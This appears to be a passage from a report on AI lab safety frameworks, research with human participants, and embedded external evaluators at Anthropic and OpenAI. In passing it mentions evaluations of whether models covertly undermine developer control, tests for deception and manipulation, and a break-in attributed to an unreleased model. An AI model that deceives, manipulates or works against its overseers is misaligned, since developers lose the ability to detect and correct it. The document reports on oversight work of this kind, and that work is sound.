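| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion. It would score three times the median, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard. Governance has the most room for improvement, because good examples exist and few companies have followed them.

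All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and no higher than 10% on having a process for discovering kinds of risk that aren't already on their lists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

The ranking deserves less attention. Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of governance, and OpenAI would be first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%. Meta is less than one point ahead of Google DeepMind. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising the score on one criterion from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, so two or three debatable judgements could put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta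 5%. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

A high score also doesn't mean that a company keeps its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. The draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. A score can also be too low, since a company may take precautions that it never wrote down. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The possibility of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

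The scores are out of date for at least two of the four labs in the table, because Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026 and Google DeepMind updated its framework in April. The 780 individual judgements may stay useful the longest, since each is published with quotations and reasons. A reader can choose a criterion, find the passage the score was based on, and check whether the company has since changed it.

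### Why studies with human participants are still rare

Neither exercise explains why there is so little evidence about users. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The researchers generally wanted to do more studies with people than they were doing. They rated how much various obstacles had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very much):

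| Obstacle | All researchers | Technical | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Ethics compliance | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1.0 |

Lack of time ranked above all of these, at 2.6. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies with human participants and wanted to go back to benchmarks, because a benchmark project gives a good result and is finished in a few months. Another thought a study in a real workplace or clinic might take ten times as long and still be smaller.

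Costs can vary widely between studies. One researcher had planned a study of how people interact with AI, using neuroscience methods, at an estimated cost of $300,000, while another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000. The planned study collapsed after it lost a grant. Recruiting can also be difficult, and one researcher had to recruit several times after scammers posed as people with the rare qualifications the study needed.

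Ethics review and career incentives get low average ratings as obstacles, although interviewees talked about both and some individual cases were severe. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks was disguising studies of people as ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided such studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research. Technical researchers found ethics rules a bigger obstacle than sociotechnical researchers did, perhaps because they had less practice with them. In companies and non-profits, there may be nobody to review a study. One non-profit manager gets around this by paying for student fellowships at universities.

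Most of the survey's participants came through a single conference and about 71% worked in universities, so the results apply more to academic research than to the labs. A company with a billion users has plenty of potential participants, and Google DeepMind has shown that a large lab can afford experiments on thousands of people. Lack of time is a more credible excuse for a lab. An eight-week trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would have filled most of the time between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2.

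Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include people superficially to make a result look valid. A lab might ask 20 volunteers whether they enjoyed talking to a model and present their answers as evidence about well-being. A control group and a measure chosen in advance would make such a study much harder to dismiss.

### Who gets inside the labs

Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. These tests often happen shortly before launch, on the final version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some dangers arise while a lab is still training a model or using it internally. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, has an interest in the argument because it wants to do more of this work inside labs. But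 the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument, since the model responsible had not been released.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, got broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

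In September 2026, Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to go further by giving outsiders access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

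| Assessor | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic has no veto but can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
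| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally; possible redactions elsewhere |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

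Anthropic's arrangement looks more generous. The company can't block METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it has the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

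Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. METR took no payment from Anthropic and had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks. Readers can see the estimate and METR's list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but they can't check much of the reasoning that connects the evidence to the estimate. They have to trust METR's judgement for that, which is still better than trusting only Anthropic's.

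OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will get at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but must leave its results on that model out of its public report. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce isn't taking payment, and it will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused.

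Outside evaluators also can't always publish what employees tell them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to report it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

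In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work.

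Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify if the company releases the model before anyone can read about the problem.

The assessments in the table focus on whether models misbehave, whether labs can detect it and how fast AI research is moving. Transluce will examine tests for manipulation, but its pilot concerns what models do, not what happens to the people they talk to. For example, none of the five assessments checks the usage data behind OpenAI's estimates of emotional reliance. An assessor inside the company could have clinicians regrade a random sample of anonymised conversations and publish only how often the clinicians agreed with OpenAI's classifier, which would reveal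 few commercial secrets.

### A checklist for reading a system card

1. Did the lab study people, or only the model? In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people using the models did much worse than the models alone.
2. Has the lab stopped reporting on a harm? Meta's bias reporting shrank from detailed results to vague mentions, which a reader of the latest report alone wouldn't notice.
3. Is the published evidence enough to support the conclusion? METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report in which Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated AI research as very low. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later.
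4. Which version did the lab test, and with which safeguards? A test of the finished GPT-6.2 Astra alone would have missed the weak refusals that SecureBio found in an early version.
5. When did outsiders get access? A test just before release couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.
6. What were the outsiders unable to publish? METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic, but not most of its best evidence.
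7. Did the lab do what its framework promised? xAI's framework promised evaluation results, and Grok 4 came out without a model card.
8. What result would have delayed the release? OpenAI publishes no passing score for its mental health tests.
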